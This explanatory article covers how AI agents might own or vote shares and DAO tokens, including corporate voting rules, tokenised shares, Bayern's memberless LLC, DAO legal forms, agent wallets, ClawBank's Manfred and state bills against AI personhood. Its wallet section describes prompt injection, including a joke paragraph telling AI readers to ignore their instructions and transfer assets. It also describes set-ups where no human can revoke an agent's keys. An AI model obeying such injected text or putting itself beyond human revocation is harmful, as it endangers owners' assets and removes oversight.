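# AI agents as owners and voters in companies and DAOs

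## How shares and tokens carry votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and most shares carry a vote. Governance tokens play a similar role in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that holds funds and makes decisions through smart contracts, usually by a vote of token holders. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. AI agents are software systems built on AI models that take actions, such as making payments or casting votes, without a person approving each one. An agent that can cast the votes attached to shares or tokens has some say in who runs an organisation and what it does with its money.

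How much say an AI agent's shares or tokens give it depends on voting rules written with human owners in mind. The company rules described here apply to listed US companies, many of which are incorporated in Delaware.

### What shareholders decide

Delaware's corporate statute puts the board of directors, not the shareholders, in charge of running the company. The board appoints the chief executive, sets strategy, declares dividends and controls most spending without a shareholder vote. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a short list of fundamental changes, the best known of which is a merger. The board normally has to approve a merger first, and then the holders of a majority of all outstanding shares have to vote for it.

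*A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) compares company voting with DAO voting and notes that shareholders also vote at the annual meeting on executive pay and on proposals from other shareholders. Management's proposals bind the company once they pass, except for the vote on executive pay ("say on pay"), which is advisory. Shareholder proposals are usually advisory too. They can be no longer than 500 words, generally have to be written as requests to the board, and can't concern ordinary business matters. Under the rules as Han and colleagues described them in December 2024, the proposer had to have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The company could also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for clearance to leave a proposal out. Quite a small owner can therefore put a proposal to a vote, but the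 board is usually free not to act on it, even if it passes by a large majority.

Director elections can also give shareholders less power than they appear to. Under plurality voting, shareholders can only vote "for" or "withhold", and a candidate with no opponent wins with a single vote in favour.

### From the owner to the meeting

Suppose Ana buys 1,000 shares of a listed company through a broker. The company's register shows Cede & Co. instead of Ana. Cede & Co. is the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a subsidiary of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which is a cooperative owned by its users in the financial industry. Ledger Insights' *How DTCC tokenization actually works* reports that DTCC's group holds almost all listed US equities. DTC's ledger credits the broker with the shares, and the broker's books credit Ana. DTC described this chain in a request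 that accompanies the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company’s Development* (2025). As the beneficial owner, Ana takes the gains and losses and decides how the shares vote.

Before each meeting the company sets a record date, and only shares owned on that date count. The morning after the record date, the company can retrieve an omnibus proxy from DTC, according to DTCC's *Issuer Services*. This document passes the voting rights to the brokers and banks that held shares on the record date, and they exercise those rights for the beneficial owners (EconoTimes, *DTCC, Broadridge Target 2027 Proxy Voting for Tokenized Equities*, 2026). Ana gets a voting form, usually online, and her instruction goes back through the broker to whoever counts the votes. She can change it until the meeting. Casting a shareholder's votes on their behalf at a company meeting is called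 proxy voting. US commercial law requires DTC and the broker each to exercise the rights in a holding as its own customer directs. The meeting can't decide anything without a quorum, which most companies set at a majority of the voting shares, present in person or by proxy.

The long chain leads to errors, and Han and colleagues list uncounted votes, more votes than shares, and confusion about who owns lent shares. Rights outside the usual ballot take extra paperwork. If Ana wants to inspect the company's list of shareholders, her broker has to send DTC the text of a letter for Cede & Co. to sign. DTCC's *Exercising Rights* gives a processing time of about six business days.

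If Ana instead saves through a mutual fund, the fund owns the shares and its manager typically decides how to vote them. Ana has no vote in the company, but she can look up how the manager voted. US funds must publish their voting records by 31 August each year, covering the twelve months to the end of June.

### One proposal through a DAO

A DAO has no annual meeting, and most DAOs have no board. Anyone who meets the DAO's conditions can submit a proposal at any time. Most DAOs then use token-weighted voting, in which each governance token counts as one vote, so money can buy voting power.

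Han and colleagues describe the four steps a proposal goes through at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which translates the long addresses of blockchain accounts into readable names. Say a developer wants the ENS DAO to pay for a security audit. The developer raises the idea on the DAO's forum, where other members comment, and then writes a draft on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and review code. Once the developer marks the draft as ready, a paid contributor checks it against the DAO's requirements and schedules a vote on Snapshot, a voting platform that 96% of DAOs use. Voting there is free because members sign a message with their wallets (the accounts that hold their tokens) instead of sending a transaction to the blockchain.

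If the draft passes, the developer turns it into an "executable proposal", which contains the transaction written in code. This goes to ENS's governor contract, the program that runs binding votes. To submit it, the developer needs the votes of at least 100,000 ENS tokens, or the help of someone who has them. Token holders then vote for or against the proposal, or abstain, this time on the blockchain. They pay a network fee to do so; the average fee on Ethereum was about $10 in 2021. Anyone can see the running tally, whereas company shareholders see no totals until the meeting is over. When voting closes, the governor contract checks the result and carries out the proposal if it has passed.

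Voting power usually depends on how many tokens an address held when the proposal appeared. This stops a holder from voting and then passing the tokens to a friend who votes them again. Many DAOs also set a quorum, usually lower than a company's because few holders turn out. Bancor, a token exchange, requires 20% for votes on its fees and 35% for changes to its governance. MakerDAO, a lending system, has no quorum, on the theory that this gives every holder a reason to pay attention.

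A developer with few tokens can reach 100,000 votes through delegation. DAO token holders assign their votes to a delegate, which can be a person or a program, and keep their tokens. The delegate can cast those votes and, in ENS, use them to submit proposals, but cannot sell the tokens. The closest equivalent in company law is a proxy, though a proxy usually covers one meeting and a delegation lasts until the holder changes it.

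### Why a DAO vote can move money

In the ENS example, the vote and the payment are steps in the same program, so nobody has to agree to the payment after the vote. Shareholder votes are not carried out automatically. If shareholders pass a proposal asking for an audit, the board decides whether to commission one. If they approve a merger, the vote has legal effect, but executives and lawyers still have to complete the deal, and a court can stop them.

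Most DAOs use a timelock to delay proposals that have passed, typically for up to several days, and for seven days or longer if the proposal changes core contracts. The delay gives developers time to react to a malicious proposal and sometimes to nullify the vote. Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a stablecoin (a token designed to keep a steady price), is the standard example of such protections failing. According to Han and colleagues, an attacker in 2022 took out a flash loan worth $1 billion, gained 67% of the votes and passed a proposal that drained $182 million. A flash loan begins and ends within a single blockchain transaction, so the attacker needed the tokens only for an instant. If Beanstalk had counted only tokens held before the proposal appeared, the attacker could not have voted with the borrowed ones.

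Votes on Snapshot do not take effect automatically. Either a core team or a group of signatories who jointly control the DAO's funds has to carry out the result, and the signatories can refuse. Some large decisions never reach the token holders. For example, Uniswap Labs, the company behind the Uniswap exchange, developed major new versions of the exchange that the Uniswap DAO neither proposed nor voted on. DAO voting therefore differs sharply from shareholder voting when it uses binding votes on the blockchain, but only moderately in other cases.

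### Owning, controlling and voting for another

Software can cast a vote because it owns the asset, controls an asset that someone else owns, or has an owner's authorisation to vote. These cases are easy to confuse because the ballot can look the same in each. Suppose Ana holds 1,000 governance tokens as well as her 1,000 shares.

An AI agent could own the 1,000 shares only if the law recognised it as a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. If the agent owned the shares, it would receive the dividends, and Ana would have no more right to object to its votes than to a stranger's. Legal ownership of the 1,000 tokens raises the same question, but the DAO's contract checks only whether a valid signature came from the address that holds them. It keeps no record of who legally owns the tokens, so an agent can vote them as an owner would even if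 no court would accept it as one.

Control means being able to operate the account. Suppose Ana moves her 1,000 tokens into an agent wallet, a crypto account from which an AI agent can send transactions within the limits of its setup. She still owns the tokens, but her ownership does not stop the agent from voting them or, unless the setup prevents it, selling them or sending them to a stranger. For her 1,000 shares, control might mean that the agent has the password to her brokerage account. It could vote and trade in her name, but the broker's records would still show Ana as the customer, and the broker could lock the account.

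Authority to vote is narrower than ownership. Ana can keep her shares and let the agent decide how to fill in her voting form, or keep her tokens and delegate their votes to the agent. Realms, a platform for DAOs on the Solana blockchain, publishes instructions for delegating votes to AI agents. The holder names the agent's wallet as delegate, the agent signs the votes, and the holder can revoke the delegation at any time. The instructions also advise against letting the agent hold governance tokens directly. That seems sound, because a delegate that goes wrong can misuse the votes from Ana's 1,000 tokens but cannot lose the tokens themselves.

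Many DAOs fix voting power, including delegated votes, when a proposal opens. If Ana revokes her delegation halfway through such a vote, the change may only take effect from the next proposal, even if the current one would empty the treasury. As a shareholder, she could replace her voting instruction right up to the meeting.

### Voting tokenised shares

A tokenised share connects the two systems by using a blockchain token to represent a holding of ordinary shares. DTC launched such a service on 28 October 2026, after SEC staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action against it for three years. The service covers shares of companies in the Russell 1000 index, US government debt and funds that track major indices. When a broker asks for tokens, DTC moves the shares into a pooled account and sends tokens to a wallet that the broker has registered. Cede & Co. stays on the company's register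 throughout.

The design separates control from recognised ownership. A broker may give Ana the keys to a registered wallet, the secret codes that authorise transactions from it, and she could in principle pass them to an AI agent. The agent could then move her 1,000 tokenised shares at any hour, though only to other registered wallets. DTC would still recognise only the broker as the holder and would hold the broker responsible for any transaction made from the wallet. DTC also has override keys that let it transfer or destroy any of the tokens, for example after a theft. An agent with the keys to 1,000 tokenised shares would have much less power than one with the keys to 1,000 DAO tokens.

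Broadridge, which runs voting systems for brokers and investors, and DTCC announced on 7 December 2026 that they would add proxy voting to these tokens (Broadridge, 2026). They are aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory review and approval. According to EconoTimes, Broadridge's smart contracts would connect tokenised holdings to meeting agendas, voting rules and verifiable results, and would reconcile tokenised holdings with traditional ones. Investors would vote through Broadridge's existing platforms, ProxyVote and ProxyEdge. The companies have not said which shares the service will cover or which regulators will review it, and they gave no figures from their tests.

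Broadridge has also worked on blockchain voting for the shares of Galaxy, a listed company, as Markets Media reported in *Galaxy Pioneers Full Ownership Rights in Traditional Tokenized Holdings*. The New York Stock Exchange plans to use Broadridge's contracts too, and Asset Servicing Times' *Broadridge to bring onchain shareholder services to NYSE* describes a framework that links voting entitlements to the authentication of a digital wallet. An AI agent with a wallet's keys might then be able to pass the check that lets a shareholder vote. It is unclear whether the DTC service will work the same way, but its reliance on ProxyVote suggests that Ana would vote much as she does now.

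Ana's vote would have the same force after her 1,000 shares were tokenised. Tokenised and traditional holdings carry the same ownership rights, according to DTCC's *SEC No-Action Letter & DTC Tokenization Service FAQ*. With her shares, Ana could still vote for directors and advise the board, which would decide whether to take the advice.

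## What an AI agent can hold today

No US state treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI agent cannot own shares, tokens or money in its own right. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, starts from this point in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) and asks how close existing company law lets software come to ownership. Software can come quite close, since an agent can control assets through a wallet or decide what happens to assets that a company owns. In either case, the legal owner is someone or something other than the agent.

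That owner is sometimes hard to identify. Suppose a developer releases an agent with its own wallet, strangers send it tokens, and the agent trades them into a larger sum. The developer might claim the money as the owner of the software, and one of the strangers might say the tokens were a loan. If the developer is bankrupt, creditors will want a share too. The agent could go on spending the money until somebody sued. A court could then find for any of these people, but it could not award the money to the agent.

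The word "agent" is confusing here because in law an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Most states also have a statute under which software can form a contract that binds the person or company using it, even if no human reviews the contract. So if Ana's agent buys shares for her, she has bought them. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that existing doctrines of this kind, including an employer's liability for its employees, provide ways to attribute an AI system's conduct to someone.

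### Shareholders, directors and managers

Delaware's corporate statute doesn't list who may be a shareholder, but a shareholder must be able to own property, which excludes AI agents but not companies or trusts. Ana could therefore put her 1,000 shares into a company she owns and let an agent decide how the company votes them. Her company would then be a legal wrapper, which is a company, trust or foundation that legally owns assets while an AI agent decides what to do with them. The broker's books would show the company as the customer, and Ana, as its owner, could replace the agent.

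Delaware law lets a shareholder appoint "another person or persons" as proxy, and software is not a person, so a company could refuse to accept an AI agent as a proxy. The agent can still fill in the shareholder's voting form in her name or tell a human proxy how to vote.

The rule for directors is the strictest. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, which excludes companies as well as AI agents. A board can ask an agent for advice and could in practice follow it every time, but the directors would still cast the votes and owe the legal duties that come with them.

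The limited liability company (LLC) is much more flexible. Its owners, called members, run it themselves or through appointed managers. Most of its rules come from a contract called the operating agreement, and under Delaware's LLC statute, courts are to give that contract as much effect as possible. Members and managers must be "persons", but the statute defines the word broadly to include partnerships, trusts, other companies and "any other individual or entity". Someone might argue that an AI agent is an entity, though a court would probably want it to have some legal existence first.

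A company can manage an LLC, although it cannot sit on a corporation's board. The managing company's own operating agreement can require it to follow an AI agent's decisions. Legal persons then formally hold every position in the structure, while the agent makes the decisions. There is normally a human at the top of the chain of ownership who can fire managers and change the agreements. Bayern proposed removing that human.

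### The LLC with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin allowed software to do business on its own account, without a bank and without its finances depending on any existing person. A program might rent server space, sell cloud storage to customers and pay its own bills. Such a program would be at a disadvantage if it could not own a server or enforce a contract. Bayern's solution was to give it an LLC, in roughly these steps:

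1. A programmer forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The programmer adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC takes whatever actions the software determines.
3. The programmer transfers to the LLC the assets that the business needs, including the rights in the software.
4. The programmer withdraws, under an agreement which provides that the LLC will carry on without members.

If all four steps work, the LLC is a legal person with no owner. It can hold property, make contracts and sue. The software itself owns nothing, and the LLC may own it. But the software controls everything the LLC has, and no shareholder or member can overrule it.

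Courts will enforce a contract that makes a payment depend on the weather or a stock index. For the second step, Bayern argues that a contract can just as well depend on the state of an algorithm. An agreement to follow a program's output would then give that output legal effect, although the law does not recognise the program itself.

The fourth step is more controversial than this one because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has run out of members. Delaware allows 90 days, or another period set in the operating agreement, for the last member's personal representative to continue the company or for a new member to join. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Neither statute sets a maximum, so an operating agreement might name a very long period, though both statutes assume that the LLC will eventually have a member again. The Revised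 Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted, is more promising for Bayern's method. It dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but does not list this rule among those that an operating agreement cannot change.

A court might reject this literal reading. Legislators seem to have included these grace periods so that a business could survive the death of its only owner, and a judge could refuse to read them as permission for a company to go without an owner permanently. The model law also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so once the last member has left, it is unclear whose agreement it is or who could sue to enforce it. No US court is known to have upheld a memberless LLC run by software.

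Bayern (2019) had a reply that does not depend on the dissolution rules. An LLC could keep one human member whom a contract prevents from changing the operating agreement, or it could have thousands of members who can act only if they are unanimous. Bayern asks whether either company really differs from one with no members. Two LLCs could also be each other's sole member, which would satisfy a rule that every LLC must have a member.

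The version with a powerless human member seems the most likely to survive in court, since it breaks no rule about membership. It also leaves more human control in place, because a judge could still order the member to appear, and a tax office or bank could ask the member for identification. Courts can also still dissolve an LLC that acts unlawfully.

Bayern adds that one permissive state could be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation. An LLC validly formed in one state could therefore probably do business in others, although some states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood or bar them from owning property.

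Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, founder of the software company Norm Ai, brought the idea to a wider readership in a 2023 essay in *Science*. They argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs by itself, according to the summary in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). This claim is about control, and an agent can operate an LLC with or without a human owner, though having one raises far fewer legal problems. Gervais and Nay also asked what lawmakers should do once software began to trade by itself. Nay now favours giving such systems a recognised legal form, so that anyone they harm has a legal entity to sue. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC) would be such a form, though it would have an owner, its single member.

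### Legal forms for DAOs

DAOs faced similar problems earlier. A smart contract can hold millions of dollars in tokens, but it cannot sign a lease, and to hold someone responsible, a court has to find a person. Wyoming has created two legal forms for DAOs.

The first is the DAO LLC, which Wyoming introduced in 2021. The statute lets a DAO register as an LLC and leave part or all of its management to smart contracts, as long as someone can still update them. It does not make the contracts members of the company. The members have limited liability. The DAO needs a registered agent in Wyoming, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it, and it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

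*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), an article by the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, attributes the slow adoption of the DAO LLC to the difficulty of finding people to represent it. Someone has to sign the forms for a bank account and answer the bank's questions about money laundering, and token holders who joined a DAO under pseudonyms may not want to.

Wyoming's second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), has existed since July 2024. A DUNA needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property and go to court in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It may run a business and pay people reasonable amounts for their work, but it cannot distribute profits to members. Uniswap's token holders voted in 2025 to adopt this form. A DUNA can use token voting, so an agent wallet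 might cast votes in it, but the wallet would not count toward the 100 members because members have to be persons.

Many other DAOs use a foundation. A Swiss foundation has a board and a state supervisor but no owners or members. In the Cayman Islands, a foundation company can carry on without members as long as it has a supervisor, who checks that the directors follow the foundation's rules. ENS uses a Cayman foundation to sign contracts and hold property off the blockchain, and its token holders can vote to appoint or remove the foundation's directors. An AI agent with enough ENS tokens in its wallet could therefore help remove the humans who run a legal entity, although it could not become a member of that entity. The law accepts foundations without owners but still requires some responsible humans, and a regulator or supervisor can generally step in.

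### Who pays when a DAO has no wrapper

Some groups hope to operate without a legal form. Reyes and Hurt (2025), in *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, describe entrepreneurs who pooled their money in 2015 to invest in other businesses. They chose not to form an entity and tried to limit their liability by doing everything through software. US courts have generally responded unfavorably to this approach.

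The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 over a trading system that offered leveraged crypto trades without registration. The founders of the company that first ran the system had handed control to the DAO, partly in the hope of putting it out of regulators' reach. The CFTC delivered its lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. The judge accepted this form of delivery and found that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group that the law treats as a unit even though it never registered. The DAO did not defend itself, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment against it. The court held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down.

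BlockEden.xyz describes the ruling as a precedent for liability rather than for standing, which seems right. It allowed the DAO to be punished but did not help a DAO that wants to own a building. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC also took the position that token holders became members of the association by voting. One of its commissioners dissented, partly because this would penalise people for taking part in governance.

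The Lido case went further by exposing individual investors to claims. Lido runs a service that lets people earn rewards on their Ethereum holdings while still being able to trade them. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's governance token, sued the DAO and four investment firms that held the token. In November 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Lido DAO could be a general partnership. Under state law, a general partnership arises whenever two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one, and each partner can be liable for all its debts. The judge let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido, but dismissed the claims against the fourth firm because the allegations against it were insufficient. The ruling came early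 in the case, and the judge assumed the alleged facts were true.

Both cases make it risky to let an AI agent vote tokens in a DAO that has no wrapper. The agent cannot be a partner or pay damages. A court could treat its votes as those of the token owner, who might then face liability that a passive holder would have avoided. No court seems to have decided whether this applies to votes that an agent chose by itself.

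### Who can sign for a wallet

AI agents have little legal recognition, but this makes no difference on a blockchain, which checks signatures. A private key is a very large secret number. Wallet software uses it to derive a public address and sign transactions, and the network accepts a transaction from that address if the signature matches. It is infeasible to work out the key from the address, but anyone who obtains a copy of the key can sign exactly as the original holder can.

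Wallets for AI agents from Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, would let bots "independently hold funds", according to the crypto news outlet The Block (quoted in White, *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*). "Hold" here means "control". How much control the agent has, and whether anyone can take it back, depends on where the wallet's keys are kept.

| Set-up | Who can sign | Who can stop the agent |
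|---|---|---|
| Account at an exchange | The exchange, when the agent places an order | The user or the exchange |
| Key held by the agent's software | Anyone with a copy of the key | Nobody, unless a person with a copy moves the assets first |
| Shared keys, two of three required | Any two of the key holders | The other two key holders |
| Smart account | The owner, and the agent within its limits | The owner |
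| Key inside secure hardware | The program in the hardware | Whoever can change the program or switch off the machine |

The first arrangement is the closest to an ordinary brokerage account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Coinbase customers could let outside agents trade crypto and derivatives from either a separate portfolio or the customer's main balance. A customer can ask for a single recommendation or give the agent an investment idea and leave the agent to act on it. Coinbase said it would add equities later. Custom limits on spending and trade size were still "coming soon", according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*. An exchange normally keeps customers' tokens at its own addresses, so an agent that trades governance tokens there may be unable to vote with them.

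Self-custody means that the agent keeps the key itself, without an intermediary. This gives the agent the most freedom and its owner the least protection. The key to an ordinary Ethereum account cannot be changed, so Ana could not lock out an agent that had copied hers. She would have to send her tokens to a new address before the agent sent them somewhere else. If the agent created the key and she never had a copy, she would have no way to move her 1,000 tokens.

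Shared keys avoid this by requiring several approvals. Ana, her agent and a recovery service might each have one of three keys, with two needed for any transaction. The agent can prepare a vote or a payment but can't complete it alone, and Ana and the recovery service can together replace the agent's key. Some systems get a similar result by splitting a single key into parts that never have to be in the same place. But a human who is asked to approve fifty transactions a day may stop reading them, which gives the agent more control in practice than one key is meant to give it.

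A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract, so it can contain rules. Ana could keep the main key and give the agent a second one that expires after a month, lets it spend at most $100 a day and works only with certain programs. She could cancel the second key with one transaction. The $100 limit would not stop the agent from voting all 1,000 of Ana's tokens every day, because voting does not spend anything. To restrict its votes, she would have to block the second key from using the DAO's governor contract or require her own signature each time. She would also need to check whether the agent had delegated her votes to another address, because that delegation would remain after she cancelled the key.

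Secure hardware can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into. Some developers use this to protect credentials from the AI model. OpenAlternative's *IronClaw*, a software directory entry, describes a system that keeps credentials encrypted and hidden from the model, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. Other developers use sealed programs to hide the key to an agent's wallet from humans. The program generates the key itself and certifies which code it is running, so outsiders can check that the developer has no copy. If the developer has also given up the power to change the code, no human can sign for the wallet or revoke the agent's access to it. Somebody could still unplug the machine, but this might leave the assets stuck permanently.

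All of these arrangements call for caution about security. Agents read web pages and emails as part of their work, and attackers hide commands in them. White imitated this attack in a joke about Coinbase's product, writing a paragraph that told any AI reading it to ignore its instructions and transfer all its assets to him. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026), a personal blog post, reports a $500,000 theft in April 2026 in which attackers compromised the software between an agent and its payment service. The agent could not tell the false transaction from a real one. Spending limits cap losses from theft or the agent's own mistakes.

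### From Truth Terminal to Manfred

The first AI system to become famous for its money was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey connected to a social media account in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a joke token called GOAT, the chatbot promoted it, and people sent tokens to the chatbot's wallet. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion within weeks, and newspapers wrote about an AI millionaire. The chatbot legally owned none of these assets. Ayrey looked after the wallet and later set up a nonprofit organisation around the project.

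On 1 May 2026, according to JBizNews, ClawBank announced that Manfred, an AI agent built on its service, had formed a US company without direct instruction. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. ClawBank also said that Manfred had a tax number, an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. In a statement quoted in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026), ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, claimed that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had previously completed the legal formation of its own corporation.

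The software may well have filled in all the forms. That does not mean that humans were absent from them.

Forming an LLC in Ohio requires little more than a person to sign the articles of organisation and a statutory agent in the state who accepts the appointment. The articles do not have to name the members. The signature does not identify them either, because the person who files the articles need not be an owner, as Stripe's *Organizer vs. registered agent* explains. Aineko's registration is therefore good evidence that the company exists, but it reveals little about who owns it.

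An AI agent can fill in the online form for a US company's employer identification number (EIN), but the form must include a human's name and taxpayer number. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires the company to name a "responsible party", generally the person who ultimately owns or controls it, who must have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. The National Law Review states that this party must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. IRS guidance also excludes nominees, who lend their name to an application without real authority over the company. According to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, an individual with the authority to bind the company must sign the form.

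BlockEden.xyz argues that if ClawBank named Conder or another human on the form, Manfred does not officially control the company, and that if it named nobody real, the form was false. The first possibility is much more likely. The form would then be accurate, because a sole owner who lets software run a business can stop using the software and so still has ultimate legal control of the company. But ClawBank's slogan, "zero-human company", would be inaccurate.

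Aineko's bank should also have a human on file, even if no human owned a quarter of the company. US rules require a bank to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, as well as one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, according to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. JBizNews reports that a manifesto in Manfred's name mentioned a bank account before Aineko was registered. If that is correct, the account must at first have belonged to some other person or company. BlockEden.xyz says instead that the account was opened in the LLC's own name.

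Companies formed in the United States are now exempt from the federal law on reporting beneficial owners to the Treasury, so BlockEden.xyz's further warning of trouble under that law looks out of date. Terms.Law advises that only certain foreign entities registered in Ohio may have to report. Aineko's owner probably does not appear in the Treasury's database either.

Only the crypto wallet needed no human identity, but it still runs on infrastructure built by Conder's existing company, Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio.

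None of these accounts names Aineko's member. *Responsibility Gap* (2026), by the software company Redwerk, repeats the claim that no human signed an approval. Rentier Digital states, without giving a source, that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor, but someone who guarantees a company's debts does not necessarily own it. Conder or Fraction Software is the obvious candidate. ClawBank could in principle have tried something like Bayern's memberless LLC, but it would surely have advertised doing so. On the evidence available, Manfred controls some of Aineko's operations, and an unnamed person or company owns Aineko.

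ClawBank now sells this process as a product. Redwerk reports that customers can order an LLC or a corporation with an EIN and put an AI agent in charge from the first day. On 18 June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai, a company that makes software for agreements, announced a contract between two of ClawBank's own incorporated agents, whose companies were both in Ohio. The agents used a Ricardian contract, which a court can read as ordinary text and a computer can carry out as code. According to Unchained, Conder told the agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and they settled on a logo.

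*ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* describes ClawBank's agents as acting with "a human only at the original filing step", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no human took part. It also lists newer ClawBank services, including one for continuous trading and one called Fight Clubs, through which agents pool capital and govern it collectively. In May, Conder had said only that Manfred's crypto trading might be ready by the end of the month. The article does not say whether Manfred itself has made any money. It also asks what would happen if one of these contracts were broken. The injured party could sue the LLC and take its assets, but might struggle to show why the agent acted as it did, especially if someone had replaced the underlying model after the deal.

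### One LLC for each agent

Meow, a financial technology company, sells much the same combination, but it is clearer who the owner is. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that from 28 May 2026 Meow's customers could ask a general-purpose AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to form a company in any US state, open a bank account, issue a card and send an invoice.

In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC through an AI assistant. The assistant asked for the company type, state, name and beneficial owner. Crawford then proved their identity on a phone with a driving licence, a Social Security number and a selfie, which went to a verification firm and never reached the AI model. The assistant then filed the papers, applied for the EIN and submitted the bank application. Meow's partner bank still reviewed the application before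 opening the account, and it can look more closely at unusual ownership. For corporations, Meow's filing partner signs as incorporator, according to Meow's *Form Your C Corp in Claude*. The agent did nearly all the work in Crawford's example, but a human or an existing company filled the role at the two points where the law required a person.

Meow encourages customers with several agents to form an LLC for each. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, argues that this keeps the accounts simple and stops a lawsuit over one agent's mistake from reaching the other agents' money. A hijacked agent could empty its own LLC's account but not the parent company's. A court can still make the parent company pay if the company mixes its money with the LLC's or otherwise ignores the separation. Crawford concedes that someone with a single agent gains nothing from a second company.

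Meow recommends that the customer's parent company own 100% of each LLC, although Crawford refers at one point to an "agent-owned LLC". By default, the LLC's profits count as the parent's for tax. The account holder sets the limits on payments, which start at the safest setting, and can revoke the agent's access with one click. If such an LLC bought shares, the parent could let the agent decide how to vote them, but could overrule it before any meeting.

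## The case for barring AI systems from ownership and office

Most US states have no statute on whether an AI system can be a legal person, so a court or a later legislature could decide that it can. To prevent that, legislators pass exclusion laws, which deny AI systems legal personhood or bar them from owning property or holding office. Supporters want these laws in place "while AI is still in its infancy", as the state senator Mark Pody put it in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

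### Someone has to answer for the harm

When a customer took Air Canada to a Canadian tribunal over wrong information from its chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, and the airline had to compensate the customer. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, sees the case as part of a wider pattern in which AI companies claim their systems' output as protected speech when a state tries to regulate it, but hold the machine responsible when the output hurts someone. Schneier calls the result "agency without accountability".

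Supporters of exclusion laws fear that legal personhood would let companies blame their AI systems for harm, as Air Canada unsuccessfully tried to do with its chatbot. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

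Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, considers what would happen to a victim's claim if an AI system were a legal person. The people who built and financed the AI could be shielded from liability, as a company's shareholders are, and the victim could sue only the AI. A company usually has assets to pay a claim, but an AI system would have only what its developer had chosen to give it. Legislators could require insurance or a bond, but nobody knows how much damage to insure against, and the developer would nearly always be the richer defendant. Courts can hold a company's owners liable (known as piercing the corporate veil), but they seldom do. Kalantry also assumes that AI does not hold or generate assets independently. That seems less certain now that agents control wallets with real money in them, but developers would have an incentive to limit an AI's assets even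 if the assumption were wrong.

Companies are legal persons too, and people have long used them to dodge liability. Supporters of a bar reply that a company's punishment eventually falls on a human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the view that corporate personhood works because a breach can have consequences for the people in control, whereas an AI system has no body to imprison and no feelings to make a penalty hurt. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, says we don't know whether a fine or a threatened shutdown would deter an AI at all.

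That seems right, but it is a better argument for keeping a human liable than for denying AI systems property. A fine compensates the victim whether or not it hurts the payer. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also points out that an agent that needs money or computing power to pursue its goals might respond to losing them.

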